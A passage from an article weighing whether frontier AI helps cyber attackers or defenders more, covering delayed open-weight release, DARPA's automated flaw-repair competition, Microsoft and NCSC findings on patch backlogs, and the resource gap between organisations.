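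Papadatos, whom the article also quotes, considers this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. A developer that underestimates a model's abilities also can't correct the mistake once it has published the model. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

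The two sides are partly talking about different models. Much research and private use doesn't require the most capable model available, so a developer could wait several months before publishing the weights and still preserve many of the benefits. The delay would give defenders time to find and repair flaws. It would mainly hurt defenders who need the strongest model and have no trusted access to a hosted one.

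This compromise is more convincing for computer security than for biology. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but developing a vaccine or changing how laboratories get their materials may take years, so a few months' delay achieves much less. The case against publishing the weights is therefore stronger for a model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting helps less in either field if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

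### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The ability to find flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A British official said that the government was now finding vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find", according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also describes using AI to detect and investigate intrusions and to automate the response to them.

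Models can also write repairs. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and provided repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. These results show that automated repair was already cheap and often successful with the models of 2025, although the competition didn't include installing the repairs on everyone's machines.

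Patching is the defenders' bottleneck. Markovic (2026), in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, describes a Microsoft report covering the year to June 2026. The median time between discovering a vulnerability in the wild and creating a usable attack had dropped to well below 24 hours. Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years, because organisations repair them more slowly than people and models discover them.

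Microsoft's investigations of real break-ins fit this concern. Attackers got in through internet-facing software in 24 percent of the intrusions it investigated, up from 15 percent a year earlier. But these are shares of the cases Microsoft handled, so they don't show how much the total number of such attacks rose, or how much of the rise was due to AI.

AI could make an organisation less secure before making it more secure. For example, an organisation might learn of 100 software flaws a month and repair them all. With AI, it might learn of 200 a month and repair 150, so its backlog would grow by 50 a month and reach 600 after a year. If AI then helped programmers avoid new flaws and discoveries fell back to 100 a month, the organisation could clear the backlog in another year by still repairing 150 a month. Attackers would have had two years to exploit the unrepaired flaws.

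The National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers will gain more in the short term. It argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a stranger's computer, the attacker may simply move on, but a defender's agent that disconnects the wrong machine could stop an entire hospital from working. Martin reports that the agency's David Chismon believes autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also predicts that attackers will have the advantage in the near term, because AI shortens key stages of their work, but it describes long-term potential for defenders.

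Defenders may have the advantage in the long run, partly because they have easier access to the best models. NCC Group, a security company, notes that defenders can use these models openly, while attackers have to take great care to avoid exposing themselves. Defenders also share what they learn, so models should have better training data for defence than for the most advanced attacks, which attackers keep secret. Defenders can also fix the flaws that models find for them, which leaves fewer for attackers to find.

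These advantages are greatest for organisations that can pay for good models and skilled staff. A large software company can search its code before release, when attackers usually can't see it. A small clinic may have no one to install the updates. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has forecast a growing divide over two years between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind, with "a large proportion" becoming more vulnerable.

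The agency also says established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen in recent attacks by AI agents. Many organisations therefore need help with patching, closing unused accounts and disconnecting old systems more urgently than they need a better model. Software makers and hosting companies could do some of this work by installing customers' updates automatically, which would also protect organisations without security staff.
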